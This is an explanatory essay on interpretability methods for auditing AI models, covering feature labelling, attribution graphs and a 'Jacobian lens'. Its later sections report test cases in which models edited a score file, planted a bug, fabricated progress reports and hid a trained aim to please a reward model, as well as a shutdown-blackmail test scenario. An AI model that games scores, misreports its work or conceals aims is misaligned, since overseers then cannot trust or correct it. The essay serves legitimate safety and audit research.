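Module boundaries mainly reduce how much of the model an auditor has to search. In a model with 10 million units split into 1,000 equal modules, labelling every unit at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours. An auditor who already knew which of the robot's modules dealt with doors could label that module in about 167 hours. This saving depends on the module containing everything relevant, and the fact that the owner locks up at night might well be stored in a module for the owner's habits.

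The auditor would first have to find the door module. One way is to switch off each module in turn and watch what the robot can no longer do. This is practical with 1,000 modules, and it gives a causal result. But if the robot fumbles with handles when a module is off, the auditor learns only that the module matters for handles. The module may also hold the rules for windows and cupboards, and the auditor can't tell from this test whether the robot represents the back door as locked.

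Modules also may not match the categories people use. Training might group units by how fast their activity changes, which part of the camera image they respond to, or which inputs tend to occur together. Neuroscientists divide the cortex into areas but still disagree about what some of those areas do. Modules are easier to interpret when a designer assigns their contents, as in a network with a separate expert for each named class, but the designer has to know the categories before training starts.

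A modular design that also controls how the modules interact could help more. The insect-inspired agent has a mechanism that decides which module controls its movements, and this mechanism became more selective during training. For the robot, a record of which module was in charge when it approached the back door would be easy to read. If every message from the door module to the planner also had to pass through a few known units, the auditor could concentrate on labelling those units and test the labels by changing the units' values. Modularity training does not guarantee such a bottleneck. A high Q allows many weak links between modules, and the planner could receive "locked" through any of them.

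## Giving names to states the model learned on its own

Even if every message from the door module to the planner passed through a few known units, someone would still have to find out what those units represented. Researchers have developed a method for this, mostly on language models. They treat a label as a guess about when a state will be active, then test the guess on inputs the labeller has not seen.

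### The labelling routine

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a routine for naming sparse-autoencoder features. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where each feature is active. For each feature, a second language model then reads 40 short passages that activated it, with the relevant words marked, and writes a description.

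The description depends on which passages are used. Passages with the strongest activity produce specific labels that miss weaker cases, while passages from the whole range sometimes produce labels too broad to be useful. If the household robot's latent responds strongly to bolted doors and weakly to jammed ones, the strongest examples would suggest the label "locked", and only the full range would suggest "not worth trying".

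Next, a scoring model receives the description and a new set of passages. In a test called detection, it predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it gets passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. In simulation, an older test, it predicts the activity at every word, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 descriptions. Fuzzing scores correlated best with these ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

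These tests check when a feature is active, but not what it does. For that, Paulo and colleagues switch the feature on while the model writes, and calculate

score = average of [ log p(label | text written with the feature on) − log p(label | ordinary text) ]

where p is the probability that the scoring model gives to the label after reading the text. If the altered text makes the label eight times as probable, that pair of texts contributes log 8, or about 2.1. One feature had a detection score of only 0.6, because the passages that activated it had no simple theme. But switching it on made the model write words to do with reputation, which was easy to describe.

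### Latents and graph nodes

To name a latent in a predictive hierarchy, the auditor would collect video clips from the robot's camera instead of text passages. The labeller would write a description of the latent from some of the clips and use it to predict the latent's activity in others. To test the description by intervention, the auditor would clamp the latent, look at the images the model generates, and check whether the planned route changes. The auditor should also record what the layer above predicted in each clip, because that prediction affects the latent's value.

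To label a clone in a clone-structured graph, an auditor would collect the moments when the model assigns that clone a high probability. Because all the clones of "closed door" share an observation, the auditor should test the label on moments that belong to the other clones. The auditor could also move the model from one clone to another and check whether it still predicts a stuck handle.

Rare states are hard to name in both designs. At the 288,000 updates a day that Byrnes estimates, a state active in one update in 10 million would appear about once every 35 days, and collecting 40 examples would take nearly four years. Paulo and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, as about 15% of the features in one dictionary of 131,000 never became active in their sample of text. Recordings from many robots would not help much, since each robot learns its own states. Generated scenes could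 fill some of the gap, though they may omit unusual cases.

### People judging latents

Researchers tested whether people could interpret learned latents long before large language models existed. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Gerrish and colleagues studied topic models, which represent each document as a mixture of topics. A topic is a latent that makes some words more probable than others, so a topic model is a small generative model of text.

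"Reading Tea Leaves" showed people a topic's five most probable words plus an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people can pick out "apple" from dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow. If a topic has no clear theme, people can only guess, and will be right one time in six. One topic learned from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people tested chose "taxis" as the intruder, though the model had learned it as part of the topic. An auditor might label this topic "politics", which fits the other four words but not "taxis".

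In a second test, people saw the start of a document and four topics, and chose the topic that did not belong. They agreed with the model about an article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but much less about one on books in general.

The models that predicted unseen text better often did worse in these tests. The one that usually predicted best had the least readable topics, possibly because its topics were correlated, so the intruder could come from a closely related topic. The tests covered only three kinds of model, with at most 150 topics each, so the pattern may not hold for other designs. Still, a predictive hierarchy is also trained on prediction error, so these results give reason to doubt that lowering the error will make its latents more readable. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) applied a similar intruder test to sparse-autoencoder features.

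### Automated labels and their scores

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 labels, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 in simulation. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did.

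Labels improved when researchers labelled sparse features instead of neurons and used better labellers. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for sparse features scored much higher than labels for neurons, and that labels written by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as those written by a person.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) ran the standard tests on features from a small Llama model. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on a very small model with text from four sources. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to label a feature from its direction alone, without example passages, then checked whether the label agreed with an existing one.

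| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | Median accuracy in detection and fuzzing | 0.75 and 0.76 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Mean detection score | 0.655–0.688 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Mean simulation score | 0.567–0.705 |
| Meng and colleagues | Best agreement with existing labels, low-numbered features | 80.5% |
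| Meng and colleagues | Best agreement with existing labels, features from the whole dictionary | 56.1% |

Guessing would score 0.5 in detection and fuzzing and 0 in simulation. Meng and colleagues' results came from a fairly early layer of the largest model they tried. At a late layer of the same model, agreement with the existing labels across the whole dictionary was at most 26.7%. They note that agreement does not prove a label correct, since the existing labels came from example passages and could be wrong.

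A detection accuracy of 0.75 is less useful to an auditor than it sounds, because the tests use about as many active passages as inactive ones. In ordinary text, a sparse feature is active in fewer than one passage in 10,000. Suppose a label matches 75% of the active passages and only 1% of the inactive ones. In a million passages, fewer than 100 are active, so a search using the label would return fewer than 75 correct matches and about 10,000 false ones. If the robot's maker used such a label to search its recordings for moments when the robot thought a door was locked, more than 99% of the matches would be wrong.

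### Labels that looked right and failed

A label can be too broad and still score well. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a neuron that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score because it covered every case where the neuron was active, although it also covered many where the neuron was inactive. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and their features become more specific.

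Suppose the robot's latent stands for "locked" and a labeller calls it "shut door". The test uses 50 clips of locked doors and 50 random clips in which the latent is inactive, five of which show doors that are shut but unlocked. The label is right on 95 of the 100 clips. If all 50 inactive clips showed doors that were shut but unlocked, it would be right on only 50. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test like the second one, which includes passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. It also uses separate articles for writing and testing labels, and two language models that test each other's labels.

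*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the labels GPT-4 had written for GPT-2's neurons. It checked whether each neuron was active for all inputs that fitted its label and for no others, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even the labels GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts named.

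The test material can also give away the answer. Neuronpedia, a public website of labelled features, stores test passages usually cut so that the feature's strongest activity falls on the middle word. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tried a rule that ignores the label and accepts a passage whenever its middle word is marked. The rule scored 0.979, while the language models that read the labels scored 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which words were marked, and a more cautious reconstruction lowered the rule's score to 0.880, which is not clearly better than the models' score. The models probably weren't relying on the cue, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. But if a rule can beat their score without reading the label, that score is poor evidence that the label is good.

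Chen then built test passages without this cue. Across 49 features, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled labels. The labels therefore carry real information, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds a related problem in tests of how well explanations help a language model predict another model's behaviour, since the predicting model can sometimes succeed without the explanation.

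Scores also vary with arbitrary choices in the test. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random choice of example passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on their smaller model, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The average score stayed fairly steady, but the ten best-scoring features with one random draw of passages were not reliably among the best with another. An auditor should therefore not use a single score to decide which labels to trust. Another problem is that features from untrained networks can also get good scores.

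### Turning a state into sentences

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that needs no list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an internal state h in words, and a second to rebuild h from the description z. Training minimises

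average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt state. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the words must contain much of the information in it. The rebuilt states accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the originals.

This would let the robot's auditor read a paragraph about its state as it approached the back door, instead of looking up thousands of latents. But the training objective does not require the paragraph to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training both models on summaries written by Claude and by penalising drift from ordinary language. They report that the descriptions contain invented details. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. They advise readers to look for themes and for claims that recur in the descriptions at neighbouring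 words.

Their intervention test worked about half the time. When the model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description of the model's state. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into states and added the difference to the model's real state. After this change, the model often ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

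A description can identify a state without describing it well, as a serial number identifies a car. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which a researcher found that such descriptions were enough to pick the right state out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The researcher took this as evidence that the training had succeeded, not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers trained on the states were better than the descriptions at sorting the states into categories. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar criticism and argues that training does not supply interpretability, so researchers have to establish it afterward.

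The describing model might also infer the main model's input and describe that instead of the state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to such methods. In the robot, the description might report a closed door because the camera shows one, without revealing whether the robot represents it as locked. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which ranks candidate concepts for a state, uses a test that would help here. It keeps the candidate list fixed, swaps in a different state, and checks whether the ranking changes.

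A describing model is trained on the states of one particular model, so it may work less well as the robot's states change. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that a describing model still worked after light retraining of the main model, and got noticeably worse only for the largest model tested. Months of learning in a house could change the robot much more than light retraining would.

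### Concepts without a word

The 42,000 words that a typical 20-year-old knows would cover less than half a percent of ten million states, so most labels have to be phrases. Many phrases are possible, but it is hard to find one that includes the right cases and excludes the rest. OpenAI gives several possible reasons why its labels failed, including that people have no words for some concepts.

People can learn some of these concepts from examples. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. They chose positions that illustrated each concept and gave them to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving them. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people lack but can learn.

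The robot's auditor could use the same approach for the latent "not worth trying", studying scenes where it was high and scenes where it was low, then sorting new scenes without help. An auditor who sorted them correctly would have learned the concept, even without a word for it. Chess makes this unusually easy, though, because positions are exact and a grandmaster can work out why one move is better than another. Four grandmasters are also a very small and expert group.

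*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines divide up the world differently, and proposes inventing words to help each refer to the other's concepts. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) tests the idea by adding a new word to a language model and training only that word's internal representation on examples of a concept, such as one-sentence answers.

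The researchers then asked the model to explain its new words. Some of its explanations seemed odd or irrelevant to people, but putting them in a prompt reliably produced the same behaviour as the new word. The paper calls these "machine-only synonyms". A definition like this could mislead an auditor, because it works on the model but doesn't help a person understand the word. A coined word is safer if it comes with examples and a second auditor, given only those examples, sorts new scenes the same way. The robot's maker could call the latent "dudway", but the word would mean little until two people agreed on which doors it covered.

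### Fixing a few labels during training

Designers could also attach some labels before the model has learned anything. Chang and colleagues suggested at the end of their study that models could build human judgments into training. In a predictive hierarchy, designers could do this by reserving one latent for each chosen concept and adding a term to the energy:

E_total = E + (κ/2) Σ (x_k − t_k)²

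Here x_k is a reserved latent, t_k is the value a person gave it for a particular scene, and κ sets how strongly the label counts. The sum covers only the labelled scenes. If a person marks the locked doors in 200 scenes, the weights below the latent learn to predict locked-door scenes from a high value. In new scenes with a locked door, a high value should then give the best prediction. The digit networks of Hinton and of Friston and colleagues used labels in a similar way for ten classes, but an adult's knowledge would require vastly more classes.

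Anchoring a thousand latents to important concepts, with 200 labelled scenes each at an assumed ten seconds per scene, would take only about 560 hours. It would give "child" and "back door" known locations from the start, so a safety rule could refer to them. Anchors might also help to label their neighbours, but with 100 links each, a thousand anchors would connect directly to at most 100,000 other states, or 1% of ten million.

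But the robot might not use the anchored latent. The extra term doesn't stop the network from also storing whether the door is locked in ordinary latents, and the planner might rely on that copy. The auditor would still have to test the anchored latent by intervention. The labelled scenes also need variety. If every locked door in them appeared at night, the latent could learn "night", and its official name would make the mistake harder to notice.

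### What the labels would cost

Labelling everything would be a large job. The figures below are based on Byrnes's example of ten million states and a billion links. The reading times are assumptions, since nobody has measured how long people take to label such a model.

| Task | Assumed time for each | Total hours | Person-years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 10 million states | 2 minutes | 333,000 | 167 |
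| Check 1 billion links | 10 seconds | 2.8 million | 1,389 |

Two minutes is just enough to watch 40 three-second clips, with no time to write or test a label. If a properly tested label took an hour, the states alone would require 5,000 person-years. A large company could pay for the smaller totals once, but not every time the robot's learning made the labels out of date.

Automation makes labels very cheap to write. Paulo and colleagues estimated a cost of $200 per million features, or $2,000 for ten million. Scoring those ten million labels with both detection and fuzzing would cost about $126,000 at their prices for an open model, 63 times as much as writing them. Scoring them by simulation would cost at least $360,000. A robot's video clips would probably cost more to process than short passages of text.

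Some recent methods put more work into each label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits descriptions to about 20 words, writes each one from 10 documents and tests it on 50 others. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent that proposes several labels, tests them and revises them. An example in the agent's instructions gives it 10 to 15 minutes per feature. At 10 minutes each, ten million states would take one agent about 190 years, but a thousand agents could finish in about ten weeks.

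### What the errors would do

Suppose 90% of the labels are correct, which is optimistic given the scores so far. A plan with 3,000 states would then contain about 300 wrong labels. If errors were independent, the chance that every label in the plan was correct would be less than one in 10¹³⁰. For a 50% chance of no errors, about 99.98% of labels would have to be correct. Links would be misread more often than states, because reading a link correctly requires correct labels at both ends. At 90% accuracy, 19% of links, or 190 million out of a billion, would have a wrong label at one or both ends.

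Most of the 300 errors would probably be harmless, such as a wrong name for a style of hubcap, but the auditor would not know which ones mattered. A plan to take a child to the garden could look safe if a single state were wrongly labeled "kitchen".

A claim about one door involves fewer states. If the route from the lock to the robot's planned movement ran through 12 states, as in the typical circuit of Korznikov and colleagues' sparse language model, there would be about a 28% chance that all 12 labels were right. Testing each label by hand for two hours would take an auditor 24 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time for a safety check.

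Using several labellers helps only if they make different mistakes. With three labellers who were each right 90% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be wrong about 2.8% of the time, leaving about 84 errors in the plan. With five, about 26 would remain. But language models learn from much the same text and may make the same mistakes. If all of them were wrong about the same 5% of states, 150 errors would remain however many models voted.

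### Trusting the labeller

With automated labelling, people no longer need to read every state, but they have to trust another AI system that they may not understand any better. In the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the describing model starts as a copy of the model it describes, so a flaw in the original, such as a tendency to confuse "locked" with "night", could appear in the labels too.

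People can check a labeller without reading all its work by labelling a random sample by hand. A sample of 1,000 labels at two minutes each would take 33 hours and would measure the overall error rate to within about two percentage points, though it would not reveal which of the other labels were wrong. Another check is to compare the labeller's score with the scores of shuffled labels and of rules like Chen's, to make sure it reflects the labels and not the way the test was built.

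A third check uses models with something deliberately hidden in them. Researchers have trained language models to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that comparing these models' states with the originals' revealed the word in most cases. The robot's maker could teach a test copy something false, such as that the back door is never locked, and see whether the labeller found it. A labeller that found 19 of 20 planted falsehoods would deserve some trust, although these may be easier to find than things the robot learned by itself.

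Interventions are the hardest of these checks for a labeller to pass by luck. Before intervening, the auditor can use the label to predict what should change and what should stay the same, such as the robot's predictions about the windows. Whether the auditor's predictions come true does not depend on the system that wrote the label.

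## How much of a transformer can be read today

Researchers have already run interventions of this kind on commercial language models, and their methods improved a good deal in 2025 and 2026. A cortex-like world model would be worth building for auditing only if it were easier to read than a transformer examined with these methods.

### Tracing one prediction

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a language model arrived at one token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Because ordinary units are polysemantic, they first train a stand-in for the blocks that transform each position in the text. The stand-in is a type of transcoder, made of features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the running state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's block and of every later one. The predicted output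 of the block at layer l is

ŷ_l = Σ_{k ≤ l} D_{k→l} a_k

where a_k holds the activities of the features at layer k, and D_{k→l} holds the learned weights that carry them to layer l.

The largest stand-in for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and matched the original's most likely next token on about 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy cases.

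The stand-in disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor guide, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They copy the original's attention pattern and add back whatever the features failed to predict. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one:

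contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight between the two

A feature with an activity of 2, linked to another feature by a weight of 0.5, contributes 1 to that feature's input. These contributions add up to the total input, so a reader can see exactly where it came from. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes those with little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain.

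In one example, the prompt named an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one from each of the last three words. Each ran through features for saying that word's first letter to features for saying "DAG". The researchers tested such graphs by turning groups of features up or down, and the effects were generally in the direction the graphs predicted.

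### What the graphs leave out

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic says that even for short prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Each graph explains only one token, so at two hours per graph, tracing an answer of 5,000 tokens would take 10,000 hours. An auditor would trace only the important tokens, but would first have to identify them.

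The graphs show what attention moved from one place to another, but not why. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". A model will probably continue with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting step, in which attention picked out that word because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, when a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model chose B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

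Unusual inputs, which matter more to safety auditors than ordinary ones, cause a different problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent what the features failed to predict. The researchers therefore could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

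A graph also shows only active features, although a suppressed feature can matter as much. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, an investigator has to ask why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them. If the household robot ran on a transformer, a graph of its decision to open the back door might omit a suppressed feature for "child nearby".

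The labels are unreliable too. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features from examples even for simple addition, where they could check every case. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. In a more systematic check, their predictions about interventions were reasonably good a few layers after the intervention but much worse many layers after it.

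Outsiders can now test the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that produces these graphs for openly available models. Neuronpedia, which hosts the graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

### Unspoken words in the middle layers

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers reported a much quicker way to read part of a model's state. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for directions in the running state that make the model likely to say a particular word, now or later. They call the tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer l, they measure how a small change in the state h_l changes the final state, and average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

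J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

They then score every token in the vocabulary:

scores = W · norm(J_l h_l)

W is the table the model already uses to turn its final state into scores for the next token, and norm rescales the numbers. The method in effect replaces all the later layers with one average step. The output is a ranked list of words, and the calculation takes only one matrix multiplication per layer.

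Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the text nor the answer, but the lens lists it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the answer became 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

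The lens directions might be only one of many places that store "spider". To test this, the researchers found representations of concepts without using the lens, then split each into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. They swapped each part separately.

| Test | Variance in the lens part | Success when swapping the lens part | Success when swapping the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
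| Naming an item the model was told to think of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a question with an unstated middle step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the second test, success with the remainder fell from 28% to 6% when the researchers held the lens directions at their original values. So a small part of the state accounted for most of the effect in these tasks.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this small part to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which many specialised brain processes run in parallel, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a space that many of them can read. The lens directions behave similarly in several ways. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. About 25 directions were active at a time, and they never explained more than 10% of the variation in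 the state. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once.

Much of the computation bypasses this space. While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in it. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An auditor who read only the lens would therefore miss knowledge that the model routinely uses.

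Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the experts it invited to respond, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the study was still changing during their discussions with Anthropic, partly because of their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which is useful but falls well short of repeating the main experiments.

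The lens has limits as an auditing tool. It can show only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, appears as two words. It produces a list that doesn't show how the items relate. In roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise, and even in the middle layers some lists make no sense to the researchers. They recommend using it alongside other methods and do not claim that every dangerous plan would appear in its output.

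### Training a transformer to be readable

The methods described so far take an existing model and try to interpret it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers to have very few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

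"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" describes transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero. The researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text, and searched for the smallest circuit that still did each task well when every other part of the model was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the model needed it for these tasks.

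The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could inspect them all.

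A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that this average must shrink as the text gets longer, so the model should fail on long lists. It did, and so did similarly capable dense models. The last step of an audit needs this kind of test, in which researchers use an explanation to predict a failure they have not yet seen.

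Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights made it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both, but they could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits readable. Byrnes's example of a world model has a billion links, at least ten times as many. Gao and colleagues describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

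Researchers are also trying to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside the dense one, with a translator at each layer that converts the state of one into the state of the other. If the translation is good, a circuit in the sparse model should explain a behaviour of the dense one. The results are preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This is close to what supporters of brain-like AI hope for, but it was found in transformers trained by backpropagation. Designers could also limit the number of nonzero weights in a predictive hierarchy, but nobody has shown that this would reduce its capability less than it reduces a transformer's.

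### The advantage of learning from human text

A language model learns from what people have written, so its training strongly favors representing the distinctions people make in words. The lens depends on this. It can label an internal direction with a word from the model's vocabulary because the model's outputs are words. Byrnes's numbered nodes have no such labels, and a robot that learned only from its camera would have none either.

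Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model's workspace consists of words because the model can act only by producing words, or because its inputs are mostly words. Either way, they expect the workspace to differ in systems with other inputs and outputs. People act with their bodies and can hold images and movements in mind, and a language model that also generates pictures might develop a visual part of its workspace. Similarly, a cortex-like robot that learned by looking at and handling things might have a workspace of shapes and movements. An auditor could generate a picture from the robot's workspace but could not read words from it.

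Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and anyone can read it. The written steps seem to help the model reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest lens directions, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on mathematics problems if it could write out its steps than if it had to answer directly. BDH-CQ works through puzzles in its hidden state, so an auditor has no such text to read.

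But the written text can omit what matters. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. As the model typed the false values, the lens listed "manipulation". Written reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning was less monitorable than before, meaning that a reader is less likely to spot misbehaviour in it.

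Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on a case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its pre-release tests of the model. A testing program had given the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model left them out of its answer and reported progress in interpretability that it had made up. The lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, so the model probably left them out because it classed them as an attack. An auditor who saw only the answer might have thought the model had overlooked them. The researchers chose these cases, which show what the lens can find but not how often it would miss something.

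They also tested models that other researchers had deliberately trained to have a fault. One had learned to cater to the biases of the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" at the start of this model's answers, even to a multiplication problem, and never did so for a normal model. But the researchers knew the hidden aim and counted those two words. An auditor who did not know it would have had to notice them among ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "prompt".

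### The four audit steps on a commercial model

Suppose a company claims that its model refuses to blackmail people because blackmail is wrong, not because it classifies the situation as a test. Gurnee and colleagues ran a directly relevant experiment on Sonnet 4.5. The model read a company's emails and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

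The researchers found the relevant representations fairly quickly by reading the lens output for six versions of the scenario and collecting about 30 tokens that indicated something artificial, including "fictional", "simulation" and "benchmark". An auditor of a cortex-like model could also compare test scenes with real ones, but would get a set of unlabelled latents.

Labelling is easier in a transformer than in any design that starts without words, but it is still uncertain. The word "fake" appeared in the blackmail scenario, where the emails were invented, and for Opus 4.5's search results. It also appeared when Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and planted its own. The same word covers being tested, being attacked and cheating, so the auditor has to work out from the context which applies. A clone-structured graph would be less ambiguous, because the links around a state show what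 leads to it and what follows.

To trace the effect, the researchers removed those directions from the middle layers. The model then called the scenario a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). The company's claim would therefore be partly wrong. In the other 167 runs the model still did not attempt blackmail, and it often gave ethical grounds in its reasoning. The same intervention on a predictive hierarchy would also shift the layers below.

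Checking is the weakest step. The researchers removed only directions that match single tokens, so the model may still have represented the test in some other form, and the true effect could be larger than 7%. Removing 30 directions at once may also have disturbed something unrelated. Researchers could use an attribution graph to look for other pathways, but the method works well on only about a quarter of prompts, and a prompt full of emails is much longer than those they usually trace.

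A behaviour repeated often enough might not appear in the lens, since routine processing can bypass it. If a transformer-based robot had walked a child out through the back door to the school bus every weekday for a year, it might do the same on a Sunday without "child" or "door" ever appearing in the list. A cortex-like robot could form the same habit, but with Rao and colleagues' separate policies an auditor would at least know where to look for it. No one has yet done an audit like Sonnet 4.5's on a predictive hierarchy, a column model or a clone graph that controls anything as complicated as a commercial assistant.
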